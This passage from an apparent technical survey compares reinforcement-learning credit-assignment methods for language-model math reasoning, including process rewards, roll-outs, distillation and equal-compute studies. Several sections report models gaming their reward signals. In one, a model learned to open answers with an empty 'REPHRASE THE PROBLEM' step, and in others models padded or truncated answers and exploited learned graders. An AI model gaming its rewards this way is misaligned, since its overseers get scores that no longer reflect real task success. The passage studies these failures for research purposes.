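The sixfold saving doesn't include labelling. Each set of labels covered more than 300,000 prefixes with 20 continuations each, or about 6 million continuations. If the batch size of 32 counts completions, the whole run for the 2-billion-parameter model used about 320,000 completions. Labelling for a single run therefore required generating far more text than it saved, so the method reduces the total number of generated tokens only if the reward model is reused for many runs.

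Setlur and colleagues also argue that VinePPO must gain less than their method because it uses the model as its own prover. But they assume almost exact values in both their theory and the planted-sequence task, so their argument doesn't account for noise, which VinePPO is meant solely to reduce.

### Why a weaker prover can help

The 2-billion-parameter supervised model was the best prover for both models, including the 9-billion one. The models being trained soon became stronger than both provers tested, but the gains continued. In a separate experiment that used step scores to guide a search for answers, a 9-billion-parameter prover helped a 27-billion-parameter model more than its own judgments did.

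A strong model often recovers from a muddled step, so its own chance of solving the problem might fall only from 0.92 to 0.90. If a weaker model used as the prover gets lost at the same point, its chance might fall from 0.45 to 0.10, which is a much clearer signal that the step was bad. The prover has to be more sensitive than the model to the quality of the steps, but it doesn't have to be better at solving the problem.

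The prover can penalize good steps that it can't use. Suppose a clever substitution raises the model's chance of success from 0.50 to 0.80 but lowers the prover's from 0.30 to 0.10. At $\alpha = 3$, its average credit is +0.30 − 0.60 = −0.30, so the model learns to avoid it. This risk should grow if the model improves while the prover stays the same. Setlur and colleagues expect that updating the prover during training would help, but they did not test this.

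### Step rewards from final answers

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, avoid step labels altogether. Their reward model is a language model $\pi_\phi$, and they define the score of an answer as

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model. They convert the score into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-r(y)})$, and train $\pi_\phi$ so that this probability predicts whether the final answer is correct. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so the score immediately splits into token rewards:

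$$r_t = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}.$$

These are the same log-ratios that Zhong and colleagues took from a preference-trained model, but here they can come from right-or-wrong labels.

Let $q(s)$ be the sum of the token rewards in a prefix. Yuan and colleagues prove that

$$q(s) = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{r(y)/\beta}\mid s\right].$$

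The ratio of the two models' probabilities for a full answer is the ratio for the prefix times the ratio for the rest. The ratio for the rest averages to 1 over continuations from the reference model, so the average ratio for the full answer equals the ratio for the prefix. The prefix score is therefore a kind of average of the final scores, between their ordinary mean and their maximum, depending on $\beta$.

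This identity holds for any two language models, even before training. It guarantees that the prefix scores are consistent with the model's own final scores, but those final scores may be wrong. It also averages over continuations by the reference model, which may differ from the model being trained.

Yuan and colleagues tested their reward models by using them to choose among several sampled answers, not by reinforcement learning. Their best version reached 50.4% on MATH, averaged over three answer-writing models and several sample sizes, compared with 47.8% for their own reimplementation of the *Math-Shepherd* method. A version trained on single answers labeled right or wrong reached 48.4% and needed 38.8 times less computation for data collection and training than the *Math-Shepherd* method. Adding step labels from roll-outs did not improve the results.

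*Process Reinforcement through IMplicit rEwards* (PRIME, 2025) uses these rewards in reinforcement learning and keeps updating the reward model during training. As Wang and colleagues describe it in their survey of post-training methods, the model writes a group of completions for each prompt, and a program checks the final answers. The trainer updates the reward model $\pi_\phi$ on those results and computes the token rewards. It then combines the rewards from each token onward with the terminal reward and subtracts a baseline computed from the other completions in the group. This requires no roll-outs from partway through an answer, and the reward model is less likely to go out of date because it learns from the current model's answers.

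Without discounting, the token rewards from position $t$ onward add up to $r(y) - q(s_t)$. The prefix score $q(s_t)$ is a baseline, so on average PRIME should act like training on the terminal reward plus a learned score for the whole answer. That score can add information because it can differ between two wrong answers, but the token rewards themselves can help only by reducing noise. PRIME's reported average gain of 15.1% on reasoning tests is relative to the starting model, so it includes the terminal reward's contribution.

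### How models exploit step scores

Step rewards that don't come from differences in value are much easier to exploit. Setlur and colleagues rewarded each step with a strong prover's success rate after it, instead of the change in that rate. The model learned to open every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and often failed to solve the problem. The prover could succeed just as well after this empty step, so the step got a high reward.

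Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame such failures mainly on adding up the rewards. They trained a process reward model on PRM800K, a dataset of individual steps that people labeled for correctness. When they used the model's scores in reinforcement learning and credited each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones, training collapsed almost immediately, and the model being trained learned to think about problems without solving them.

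One of their training examples shows how this happens. The model had to rotate a complex number around a point. It spent three steps planning and six calculating, and made its first mistake in step 5. The last row uses PURE, their alternative method. All figures omit the baseline.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step score | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.53 | 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.22 | −0.32 |
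| Sum from the step on | 2.54 | 1.57 | 0.82 | −0.17 | −1.07 | −0.54 | −1.24 | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| PURE | −0.14 | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.27 | −0.32 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.08 | −0.05 |

The sums strongly reinforce the planning and discourage the calculation, including its correct first step. An answer that stops after the planning would keep the positive scores and avoid the negative ones. In their survey, Wang and colleagues note that summing also accumulates the reward model's errors.

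PURE makes an answer only as good as its worst step. Every step up to the worst one gets the minimum score as its credit, and later steps get zero. To fit this into existing software, Cheng and colleagues multiply each score by a weight that is largest for the lowest scores:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\,r_i,$$

and then sum the results as usual. As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, only the worst step keeps its score. The table uses $T = 1$, where the rule is softer but still gives the most negative credit to the first mistake.

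Extra steps cannot raise the minimum step score, so padding an answer no longer increases the reward. But each extra step risks a low score, so models have an incentive to write fewer. Cheng and colleagues saw models cut their answers to a single step or none, and they chose a different baseline to help prevent this.

In tests on three Qwen2.5 models, PURE with step scores alone matched the performance of training on checked final answers with about 30% as many training steps. Adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems gave the best result, an average of 53.3% on five mathematics tests for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The speed comparison doesn't account for the human labels in PRM800K, which provide information that final answers don't.

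A program that checks answers can also reinforce bad behaviour. Cheng and colleagues found that long, repetitive answers could ruin training within five updates if the checker accepted them.

### Step scores only where every answer fails

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses the process reward model only when final answers give no signal. If a group contains both correct and wrong answers, the update is ordinary GRPO. If every answer is wrong, each step gets the sum of its own score and all later scores, normalized by the group's mean and standard deviation. Step scores are unnecessary when every answer is correct.

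All-wrong groups are common. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that answered each problem eight times got every answer wrong on 46% of MATH problems and 83% of problems in the harder DAPO-MATH collection. One pass of GRPO through the data reduced these shares by only about 5 percentage points.

Averaging the six mathematics tests in the paper gives these accuracies for the smaller model:

| Training | Average accuracy |
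|---|---|
| GRPO | 24.8 |
| Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO | 26.6 |
| Product of step scores as the only reward | 10.0 |
| Product of step scores, only when all answers fail | 26.7 |
| Step credits on every problem, no final check | 21.7 |
| VeriGate | 27.8 |

Restricting the process reward model to groups in which every answer was wrong made by far the largest difference. With this restriction, credit for individual steps added only 1.1 points over a single score for the whole answer. Agrawal and colleagues report average relative gains over GRPO of about 20% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one, which correspond to average gains of 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points. The larger model's biggest relative gain was on AIME, where accuracy rose from 6.67% to 10%, which is one more problem solved out of 30.

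They also tested for exploitation on problems the model had never solved. After training on the product of step scores, answers averaged 0.51 according to the reward model used in training but only 0.03 according to a different one, *Math-Shepherd*. With VeriGate, the averages were 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. VeriGate thus led to much less exploitation of the reward model, but both methods solved fewer than 2% of these problems.

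Agrawal and colleagues prove that VeriGate's credits stay the same if all the summed scores in a group are shifted or scaled equally. However, raising every step score by 0.1 doesn't shift the sums equally, because the sum for a step with ten steps left rises by 1.0 and the sum for the last step rises by 0.1. The update then favours early steps and longer answers. The main protection against this is probably that the final check takes over as soon as one answer in the group is correct.

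### Credit from a teacher's probabilities

A stronger model can also score an answer by how likely it would have been to write each token. In on-policy distillation, the model in training, called the student, writes the answer, and a frozen teacher reads it. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *OPPO*, give the resulting credit for a token as

$$c_t = \log\frac{\pi_T(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)},$$

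where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.40 and the teacher would have given it 0.10, the credit is −1.39. If the teacher would have given it 0.80, the credit is +0.69.

Using a teacher takes much less compute than roll-outs, because the teacher generates no text and only processes the student's existing text in one pass. A larger teacher needs more compute for that pass, but processing text is much faster than generating it.

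The teacher also provides information that the terminal reward lacks. A right-or-wrong score conveys at most one bit about an answer, and nothing if every answer in the group fails. The teacher gives a separate number for every token, based on what it learned in its own training. If a failed solution of 1,000 tokens goes wrong at one substitution, the teacher's probabilities can show where the error is after one attempt.

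The same number also reflects irrelevant differences. A teacher that gives "therefore" a higher probability than "so" will penalize "so" even in a perfect proof. Plain distillation also ignores whether the answer was correct, so it moves the student towards the teacher even where the teacher is wrong.

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 don't need a stronger model as a teacher. In self-distillation, the teacher is the student with the correct answer added to its prompt. If the answer is 42, adding it makes steps that lead to 42 more likely, so comparing the probabilities with and without the answer suggests which steps were useful. The trainer already has the correct answer, but the terminal reward uses it only to mark the result right or wrong.

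OPPO turns these comparisons into an estimate of value. It uses the same Bayesian sum of evidence as TPPO's critic, but reads the evidence from the model's probabilities instead of training a critic. For each token it computes

$$\log\lambda_t = \log\pi(y_t\mid s_t, y^*) - \log\pi(y_t\mid s_t),$$

where $y^*$ is the correct answer, and adds this to the running log-odds of success. For small changes, the advantage is roughly $V(1-V)\log\lambda_t$, so tokens matter most while the outcome is still uncertain.

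The second term should be the token's probability in answers that fail, but OPPO uses its overall probability, which is easier to compute. This shrinks large changes in the estimated chance of success. For example, the third step of the four-step solution raised the chance of success from 0.20 to 0.85. That step is 23 times as likely in successful answers as in failed ones but only 4.25 times as likely as it is overall, so even with perfect probabilities, OPPO would raise its estimate to only 0.52.

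Li and colleagues report gains of up to 6.0 points on the AMC 2023 competition and 5.2 on AIME 2024 over GRPO and two other methods, with larger gains on longer answers. In their method, the final check of the whole answer determines the sign of every token's credit, so a harmful step in a correct answer never gets negative credit.

*GEAR* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the comparison only to adjust GRPO's advantage. It measures how much less likely each token becomes when the model sees the correct answer, and rescales this divergence to between 0 and 1. Tokens with high divergence get less credit in correct answers and more blame in wrong ones. A segment starts when divergence rises sharply and ends when the model becomes much less certain about what comes next. Every token in the segment gets the same weight.

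High divergence often occurred at words such as "So", "But" and "Therefore". Li and colleagues interpret these as points where the reasoning changes direction, although some of the divergence may reflect only wording. On eight tests of mathematics and tool use, GEAR beat GRPO with models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, by up to about 20% where GRPO was weakest. But GEAR multiplies GRPO's advantage by a weight, so the credit is zero when every answer in a group fails. Plain distillation from a teacher would still provide a signal for those problems.

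## Experiments that give every method the same compute

Many of the gains from roll-outs and step rewards were measured by comparing methods after the same number of updates, even though one method had generated far more text than the other. Singh and colleagues instead gave every method the same budget, measured once in generated tokens and once in GPU time. They did 1,668 training runs with six Qwen and Llama models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They preregistered each study by writing down its hypotheses, main comparisons and budget beforehand, but kept these plans in their own files rather than in a public registry.

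The basic method cuts each answer at five fixed positions, samples four continuations from each cut, and adds the estimated change in value across each segment to GRPO's advantage. The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems from the two hardest levels, with at most 380 tokens per answer. Every update used eight answers to each of eight problems. Accuracy was the share of correct answers when the model answered each of 200 test problems eight times.

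### Ahead per update, behind per token

After the same number of updates, the model trained with roll-outs was 1.5 percentage points ahead of outcome-only GRPO. But training with roll-outs used up the budget of 12.25 million tokens after 50 updates, while GRPO made 584 updates with the same number of tokens. When both had used the full budget, GRPO was ahead by 14.3 points. A repeat with twelve new seeds gave almost the same lead, 14.9 points.

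Measuring compute by GPU time penalizes roll-outs less, because the continuations need no gradient computation. With those twelve seeds, the runs with roll-outs finished in 0.14 hours on an H200 GPU, while the GRPO runs took 0.43 hours. After 0.14 hours, GRPO was already 7.8 points ahead. Each update with roll-outs took almost four times as long as one without, and the per-update results show no sign of a fourfold benefit.

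At equal tokens, GRPO also won by 8 to 10 points with three Qwen3 models and by 9.8 points on GSM8K.

The low limit on answer length exaggerates the gap. About three quarters of answers hit the limit at first. By the end of the budget, that share had fallen to 22% with GRPO but was still 67% with roll-outs, so part of GRPO's gain from its extra updates came from learning to finish within the limit. With a limit of 768 tokens, only 20% of the initial answers were too long, and GRPO's lead at equal tokens shrank to 6.6 points.

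### Fewer continuations, critics and extra steps

The randomness of the continuations adds little noise to this update, so using fewer of them should help. Singh and colleagues tested this and also tested a learned critic that uses no continuations. The critic is a linear regression that predicts the value of a prefix from the model's internal state. It either credits each segment with the change in predicted value or serves only as a baseline. The table gives each method's accuracy minus GRPO's, in percentage points. The equal-time comparison stops when the faster of the two runs has used all its tokens.

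| Added to GRPO | Training hours (GRPO: 0.43) | Equal tokens | Equal time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four continuations per cut | 0.14 | −14.9 | −7.8 |
| Two continuations per cut | 0.16 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| One continuation per cut | 0.20 | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| Critic, change in value | 0.54 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Critic, baseline only | 0.53 | +0.7 | −0.7 |

The baseline critic's lead of 0.7 points is statistically significant, but it appeared only at the last evaluation, and the time spent fitting the critic more than offset it. The critic was also not very accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.057, compared with 0.076 for always guessing the average value and 0.010 for four roll-outs. A better critic, such as the one in TPPO, might do better.

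The small number of updates explains much of the roll-outs' deficit. In a pilot with three seeds, taking four optimizer steps on each batch instead of one raised accuracy with roll-outs from 26.0% to 33.7%, about half the way to GRPO's 40.8%. The same change lowered GRPO's accuracy to 34.9%. A method that makes only 50 updates can take larger steps, or more of them, but the main comparison used the same learning rate for every method. Tuning it separately for the roll-out runs might have narrowed the gap further.

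A later study with the 768-token limit let the dense methods exceed their token budget until they had trained for as long as GRPO. It included two methods that get more out of each sample. One trains on the continuations as well as the original answers. Like VinePPO, the other uses only differences in estimated value as credit and takes several clipped steps per batch (four here). GRPO raised accuracy from 36.1% to 46.7% by the end of its budget.

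| Method | Equal tokens | Equal time |
|---|---|---|
| Four continuations per cut | −6.6 | −3.3 |
| One continuation per cut | −4.2 | −1.1 |
| VinePPO-style credit, four steps per batch | −3.0 | −1.1 |
| Training on the continuations | −4.6 | −5.2 |

The method with one continuation scored 1.1 points below GRPO, which could be chance, and it reached GRPO's final accuracy after 25% more training time. The VinePPO-style method improved fastest at first and then levelled off near 45%. If the comparison had stopped at the original token budget, the result would have looked like a tie.

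Training on the continuations did worst because computing gradients also takes time. The update alone took 45 seconds per iteration, compared with 6 seconds for GRPO. Reusing existing text saves tokens, but with small models and short answers, GRPO's updates take longer than generation.

### What finer credit adds to an update

Singh and colleagues also asked whether one could predict these results without training. Let $u_{g,t}$ be the log-probability gradient of token $t$ in answer $g$. A method that scores only whole answers gives each answer one weight $w_g$, so its update is

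$$\sum_g w_g \sum_t u_{g,t}.$$

If all tokens in an answer get the same credit, the possible updates from eight answers fill a space of at most eight dimensions. Credit that varies within an answer can produce updates outside that space. For a single answer with two tokens, weighting the whole answer can only give a multiple of $u_1 + u_2$, while credits of +1 and −1 give $u_1 - u_2$. Shaping can also produce updates outside the space. A potential of 0, 1 and 0 along the same text adds credits of 0 and −1, which add $-u_2$ to the update, although this addition averages zero over many answers.

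Their appendix states exactly when the two kinds of update coincide on a given batch. Token credits $c_{g,t}$ produce the same update as some weighting of whole answers if and only if

$$c_{g,t} = w_g + n_{g,t}, \qquad \sum_{g,t} n_{g,t}\,u_{g,t} = 0.$$

Weighting whole answers can reproduce a per-token update only if the credit is constant within each answer, apart from differences that cancel in the gradient. A token with probability 1 has a zero gradient, so its credit makes no difference. Two answers with the same opening have identical gradients there, so moving credit from one copy to the other doesn't change the update. Sullivan and Koller's theorem relies on this fact. If all the token gradients of eight 300-token answers are linearly independent, per-token credit can produce updates in a 2,400-dimensional space, while weighting whole answers reaches only an eight-dimensional part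 of it.

An update can lie largely outside the space even when credits are randomly shuffled, so this proves little. For roll-out credit, the part of the update outside the space had 86% of the update's length on average. When the same credits were randomly shuffled among the tokens of each answer, the figure was 95%.

The alignment test therefore measures the cosine similarity between that outside part and the outside part of a reference gradient estimated from separate continuations. Roll-out credit averaged 0.84 in four such measurements, compared with about zero for shuffled credit and for log-ratios between the current model and its starting version. This looks like strong evidence for roll-outs because, to first order, a step-level update improves on its nearest whole-answer equivalent only if the two outside parts point the same way.

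But each batch has different answers, so GRPO's update lies in a different eight-dimensional space each time. For right-or-wrong rewards, Singh and colleagues prove that GRPO's average update for a prompt is the gradient of the success probability times a positive number. A high alignment therefore shows that one batch with finer credit provides some of what GRPO provides by averaging over many. The advantage of finer credit is less noise, but the alignment test doesn't measure noise or the number of tokens.

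A second test, which they call efficiency, includes both. For an update $u$ and a reference gradient $\hat h$, it is

$$\frac{\left(\mathbb{E}\langle u,\hat h\rangle\right)^2}{\mathbb{E}\|u\|^2}.$$

The numerator is the average progress in the right direction, and the denominator is the average squared size of the update, including noise. With four continuations per cut, the efficiency was 1.56 times GRPO's per update and 0.145 times GRPO's per generated token. The test also correctly predicted that one continuation per cut would work better than two, and two better than four.

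The formula overestimated the size of the effects. If a critic that is 1.36 times as efficient per token were equivalent to GRPO with 1.36 times as many tokens, it would have led GRPO by 2.0 points on average during training, but it led by 0.2. The formula assumes that each method takes a step of the ideal size, which is larger for a less noisy update, but all methods used the same learning rate in training. It also describes only a single step from the untrained model. The error is small compared with the roll-outs' deficit of 7 to 15 points, but it is as large as the gains one might hope for from a critic.

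### When the signal gets too much weight

In a separate study, every method made 32 updates at a learning rate ten times as high. Singh and colleagues rescaled the roll-out credit and added it to GRPO's advantage with a weight $\alpha$. With weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, accuracy was within 3 points of GRPO's, despite the good alignment. With a weight of 5, it ended 12.4 points lower.

Setlur and colleagues found that weights of 3 and 5 worked best, but they applied them to changes in success rate without rescaling them, and these changes are usually small. After the rescaling used here, a weight of 5 makes the roll-out signal about five times as large as the outcome signal.

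The alignment did not decline as the model got worse, and it never fell below 0.969 in checkpoints taken during two runs with a weight of 5. Answers stayed the same length, but the model's choices became much more random, and its KL divergence from its starting point was about 30 times as large as with a low weight. Singh and colleagues suggest that the model was over-optimizing the roll-out signal.

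A flaw in the signal would fit this explanation. Continuations in this study were limited to 200 tokens, while answers could have 380. A continuation from an early cut in a 350-token solution would usually hit the limit before reaching the answer, so the estimate there would be too low. The reference gradient used the same short continuations and would share the error, so even perfect alignment with it could not reveal the problem. The shuffling result offers some support, since at a weight of 4, shuffled credit did 7.4 points less damage than unshuffled credit, as expected if the harm came from a consistent error rather than noise. The studies at equal compute avoided this problem by letting each continuation use the rest of the answer's limit.

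Accuracy fell much further, to 4.3% compared with 40.8% for GRPO, when a frozen process reward model (a learned grader) supplied the rewards. Adding the check of the final answer did not help. When the same model's scores served only as a baseline, accuracy was within 0.2 points of GRPO's. The difference illustrates that an unreliable score is much safer to use for reducing noise than as a reward to maximize.

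### Choosing problems instead

A trainer can also use extra computation to choose problems. GRPO learns nothing from a problem when the model's answers to it are all right or all wrong, so the aim is to train on fewer such problems. Singh and colleagues had a small critic read 24 candidate problems before each update and predict the model's success rate on each, without generating any text. They then trained on the six problems with predicted rates closest to 50%, plus two chosen at random.

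Choosing problems raised accuracy by 1.7 points for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.8 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B with the same number of tokens, averaged over more than 50 seeds each. With the same amount of time, the gains were 1.0 and 0.5 points. The gains also appeared on 1,543 test problems that no earlier study had used. Picking eight of the 24 candidates at random did not help significantly. Four other models showed no significant gain on the same training problems.

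Accuracy rose in only some settings, while the share of groups containing both right and wrong answers rose in all of them, so the larger share alone doesn't explain the gain. Accuracy tended to rise when the candidates were hard for the model, with an average predicted success below 50%, so that aiming for 50% meant easier problems. This rule correctly predicted five of six later results. When the critic instead aimed for a success rate of 25%, the gain disappeared.

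Even this gain mostly reflects faster learning early in training. On Qwen3-0.6B, the lead of choosing problems over GRPO fell from 1.9 points to a statistically insignificant 0.5 when both methods trained for twice as long. Doubling GRPO's learning rate helped that model as much as choosing problems did. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO came within half a point of choosing problems when its learning rate started at twice the usual value and declined to zero. A dense reward that gains one or two points over an untuned baseline may therefore help no more than a better learning rate would.

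Adding roll-out credit lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on average in a test on very hard problems, where 89% of groups had identical outcomes. The test used only three seeds, but the result is not surprising. Supporters of dense rewards often recommend them for problems on which every answer fails, but if nearly every continuation fails too, the estimates contain almost no information about which steps were good.

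### Why VinePPO saved time

These results seem to contradict those of Kazemnejad and colleagues, who found that roll-outs reduced training time by a factor of 1.5 to 3. But the two studies have little in common beyond the basic idea.

| | VinePPO | Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rival in the time comparison | PPO with a critic | GRPO |
| Starting models | Fine-tuned on the same problems | General instruction-tuned models |
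| Cuts | After every reasoning step | Five fixed positions |
| Continuations per cut | 9 | 1, 2 or 4 |
| Longest answer | 1,024 tokens | 380 or 768 tokens |
| Optimizer steps | 16 per 512 answers | 1 or 4 per 64 answers |

The choice of baseline probably matters most. PPO has to run and train a critic, which predicted values poorly in those experiments, while GRPO has no critic. Kazemnejad and colleagues also compared VinePPO with GRPO and found that VinePPO did better, but they gave both methods the same number of training answers, and their published curves of accuracy against time include only PPO and VinePPO.

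The two studies also had different results for the number of continuations. Going from one to nine per cut shortened VinePPO's total training time, whereas Singh and colleagues found that one was better than four. This could be because the two methods form credit differently. VinePPO's credit is only the difference between two estimates, so at a success rate of 50%, its variance is 0.5 with one continuation per cut and 0.06 with nine. In the other study, most of the noise comes from GRPO's advantage, and more continuations do not reduce that noise.

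The experiments also differ in how much the model could still learn from more answers. GRPO's 584 updates went through the 562 training problems about eight times, and accuracy kept rising, while the run with roll-outs had not finished its first pass. VinePPO also went through its training problems about eight times, but its models had already trained on the solutions to those problems before reinforcement learning began. More answers to the same problems may therefore have taught them less, and making better use of each answer may have helped more.

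The VinePPO-style method in the 768-token study is the closest to a direct test, and it came within about a point of GRPO at equal time. However, it used fewer cuts and continuations than the original VinePPO, and a different model.

The results at equal compute cover only models of up to 4 billion parameters, answers of up to 768 tokens and mathematics problems with numerical answers. The equal-compute tests of roll-outs used only Qwen models. In the study with equal numbers of updates, 43 runs with Qwen2.5-7B tried nine weights for the roll-out credit, and none of the weights gave a higher average gain than GRPO. Two runs with Phi-4, a Microsoft model, gained 9.3 and 8.0 points over GRPO, but each used a single seed.

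It is hard to say whether longer answers would make roll-outs compare better or worse with other methods. More tokens mean more noise for roll-outs to remove. With a fixed number of cuts, the ratio of continuations to original text stays the same, but generation usually takes up more of the training time when answers are long. The comparison by time would therefore move closer to the comparison by tokens, which is less favourable to roll-outs.

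### Trees with a fixed budget

Trees of answers make better use of the same compute, because every finished branch is also a training answer. To set its budget, *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the model write four complete attempts and then two new endings for each, starting from random points. An ending is about half as long as a full attempt on average, so the twelve attempts take as much text as eight separate ones. *R²-Searcher* (2026), which studies models that search for information, also derives that a tree gives about 1.5 times as many attempts for the same amount of text. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that trees save agents calls to outside tools as well as tokens. However, the additional attempts in any tree are not independent samples.

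Hou and colleagues found that trees beat separate answers at roughly equal tokens, but Singh and colleagues found that training on the continuations did worse than GRPO. To match the tokens, Hou and colleagues gave GRPO more answers to each problem and kept the number of updates the same for both methods, whereas Singh and colleagues let GRPO make more updates. With two continuations at each of five cuts, an update takes about six times as much text as a GRPO update, so GRPO makes about six updates for every one with continuations. The extra updates make GRPO a much stronger baseline if further updates are still improving the model quickly.

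Methods that generate the same number of answers can still use different amounts of compute. *TreeAdv* (2026) compares ways of dividing 16 answers per question among one, two or four trees. An instruction-tuned model did best with a single tree, where the answers share the most text. A base model, which has had only pretraining, did best with four trees and more varied openings, but this setting also used the most tokens.

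The clearest evidence for finer credit comes from *d-TreeRPO* (2025), which trains diffusion language models. These models fill in many positions of a text over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. The method samples answers as a tree that branches four ways at two levels, giving 16 answers, and assigns credit to each step. It was compared with a version that keeps the tree but gives every token only the final reward of its answer, and with one that samples 16 separate answers. Step-level credit did better than both, by a small margin in some tasks and a large one in puzzles such as Sudoku. The gain over the first version must come from the credit, because both generate the same amount of text from the same tree. This shows that finer credit can help once the tree exists, but not whether using the same compute for more updates would have helped more.

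## Experiments that vary success rate, length and granularity

In most of the experiments so far, the model and the problems determined the success rate and answer length. The experiments below deliberately vary these, or the size of the unit that receives credit, so they test more directly why a signal for unfinished text sometimes helps.

### When the model never succeeds

Roll-outs from a model's half-finished attempts find, on average, no more correct answers than the same number of fresh attempts. The value of a prefix is the average value of its possible continuations, so the chance of success averaged over the prefixes a model writes equals the chance from the start. If a model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, 1,000 continuations from its own prefixes contain 0.01 correct answers on average, the same as 1,000 fresh attempts.

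*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tested this situation with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model reads the list of connections in a star-shaped graph and has to write the path from the centre to a given tip. It never solved the hard version, in which the star has ten arms of ten nodes each. Prakash and Buvanesh trained the model with Dr. GRPO, VinePPO, the progress rewards of Setlur and colleagues, and a method that rewards getting at least one of several answers right. The success rate stayed at zero with all four, although the two methods with roll-outs trained for about five times as long as the others.

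On an easy version with three arms of three nodes, the same model started with a success rate of about 20%. All four methods learned this version, so a programming error probably didn't cause the failure on the hard one. VinePPO needed fewer iterations than Dr. GRPO. The easy version also needs shorter answers, so the two versions differed in more than the starting success rate.

Stronger provers didn't help either. One solved about 65% of the hard graphs and gave nonzero credit to about half of the steps. The other solved about 85% and gave nonzero credit to about 60% of the steps. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers were too unlike the model, but the provers may also have been too strong. Training used best-of-4 versions of them, and a prover that solves every graph 65% of the time would succeed 98.5% of the time with four tries, so a good step could barely raise its success rate.

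Changing the training data did work. When half of the training graphs had five arms of five nodes, a model trained with Dr. GRPO learned to solve the hard graphs from the terminal reward alone. Graphs that were easier still did not help. With two arms of five nodes, the model learned to explore two arms and then guess, and with five arms of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly in the list. A mixture of all four kinds worked, so the trainer didn't have to know beforehand which difficulty would transfer.

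The model and algorithm were the same for all these mixtures, so the improvement must come from the data. But star graphs are a favourable case, because the same search procedure solves graphs of every size. For a research-level proof, it may be harder to find a simpler version that teaches the missing skill.

### Partial credit for failed answers

A signal can distinguish between failed answers if it contains information that the model's own continuations lack. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a signal for one AIME problem, which asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The answer is 117. A judge model with 32 billion parameters checked each finished answer for five known milestones, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. A correct answer scored 1, and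 the near miss 118, which counts the origin twice, scored 0.6. Repetitive or badly formatted answers lost points.

The experiment started with three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: the original, a copy fine-tuned towards the correct solution and a copy fine-tuned away from it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to this problem.

| Starting model | Before RL | Right-or-wrong reward | Partial credit |
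|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned towards the solution | 26.6 | 85.9 | 86.7 |
| Original | 3.9 | 10.2 | 92.2 |
| Tuned away from the solution | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Partial credit made a large difference when the model rarely succeeded and almost none when it often did. In the last row, the average reward rose to about 0.6, which is the reward for reaching all five milestones or for the near miss, but the model never gave a correct answer. Fine-tuning had made it almost impossible for the model to write the correct ending, and rewards can only reinforce text that the model samples.

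The judge gave each finished answer a single score, so the gain came from outside information about which failures were closer to the solution, not from credit for unfinished text. That information was specific to one problem, which was used for both training and testing. A process reward model that has to judge thousands of unfamiliar problems will be much less accurate.

The right-or-wrong reward might also have done better in a longer run. At a success rate of 3.9%, 27% of groups of eight answers contain at least one success. In a second task, Qwen2-7B had to produce a film quotation that begins "life is like a box of chocolates". Training with only a right-or-wrong reward raised its success rate from 3.5% to 99.9%, but it made little progress in the first 40 steps.

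For this task, the graded reward was based on edit distance, the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn the answer into the quotation. Qwen3-1.7B's success rate rose from 0.5% to 10.0% with the right-or-wrong reward and to 48.8% with the graded one. Qwen3-8B never produced the quotation before training and didn't learn it with either reward. It failed even though edit distance can rank wrong answers, so Clay and colleagues go too far in suggesting that a dense enough reward removes the need for initial successes. Perhaps Qwen3-8B's answers were all about equally far from the quotation.

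### Tokens or segments

The value estimates in earlier sections applied to units ranging from single tokens to thirds of an answer. *Beyond Sharpening* (Fan, 2026) found that in several models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, the chance of success varied 1.5 to 3.9 times as much across segments as across tokens.

Even tokens that looked pivotal had little effect on the chance of success. Fan took answers in which the model always chose its most likely token and found single tokens whose replacement turned a wrong result into a right one. When the rest of the answer was sampled at random instead, the replacement changed the chance of success by only −0.01 to +0.04 at a temperature of 1, and raised it by 0.05 to 0.14 at a temperature of 0.6. A single fixed continuation can therefore greatly exaggerate how much a token matters, because a small change of wording can lead to a different continuation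 that happens to reach the right answer.

Some segments did affect the chance of success. Fan estimated that chance at eight positions in each answer, and the two largest changes made up 71–84% of the total change. Noise alone produces some concentration, so Fan compared the answers with simulated ones that had no key steps. Between 51% and 68% of wrong answers were more concentrated than 90% of the simulations, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

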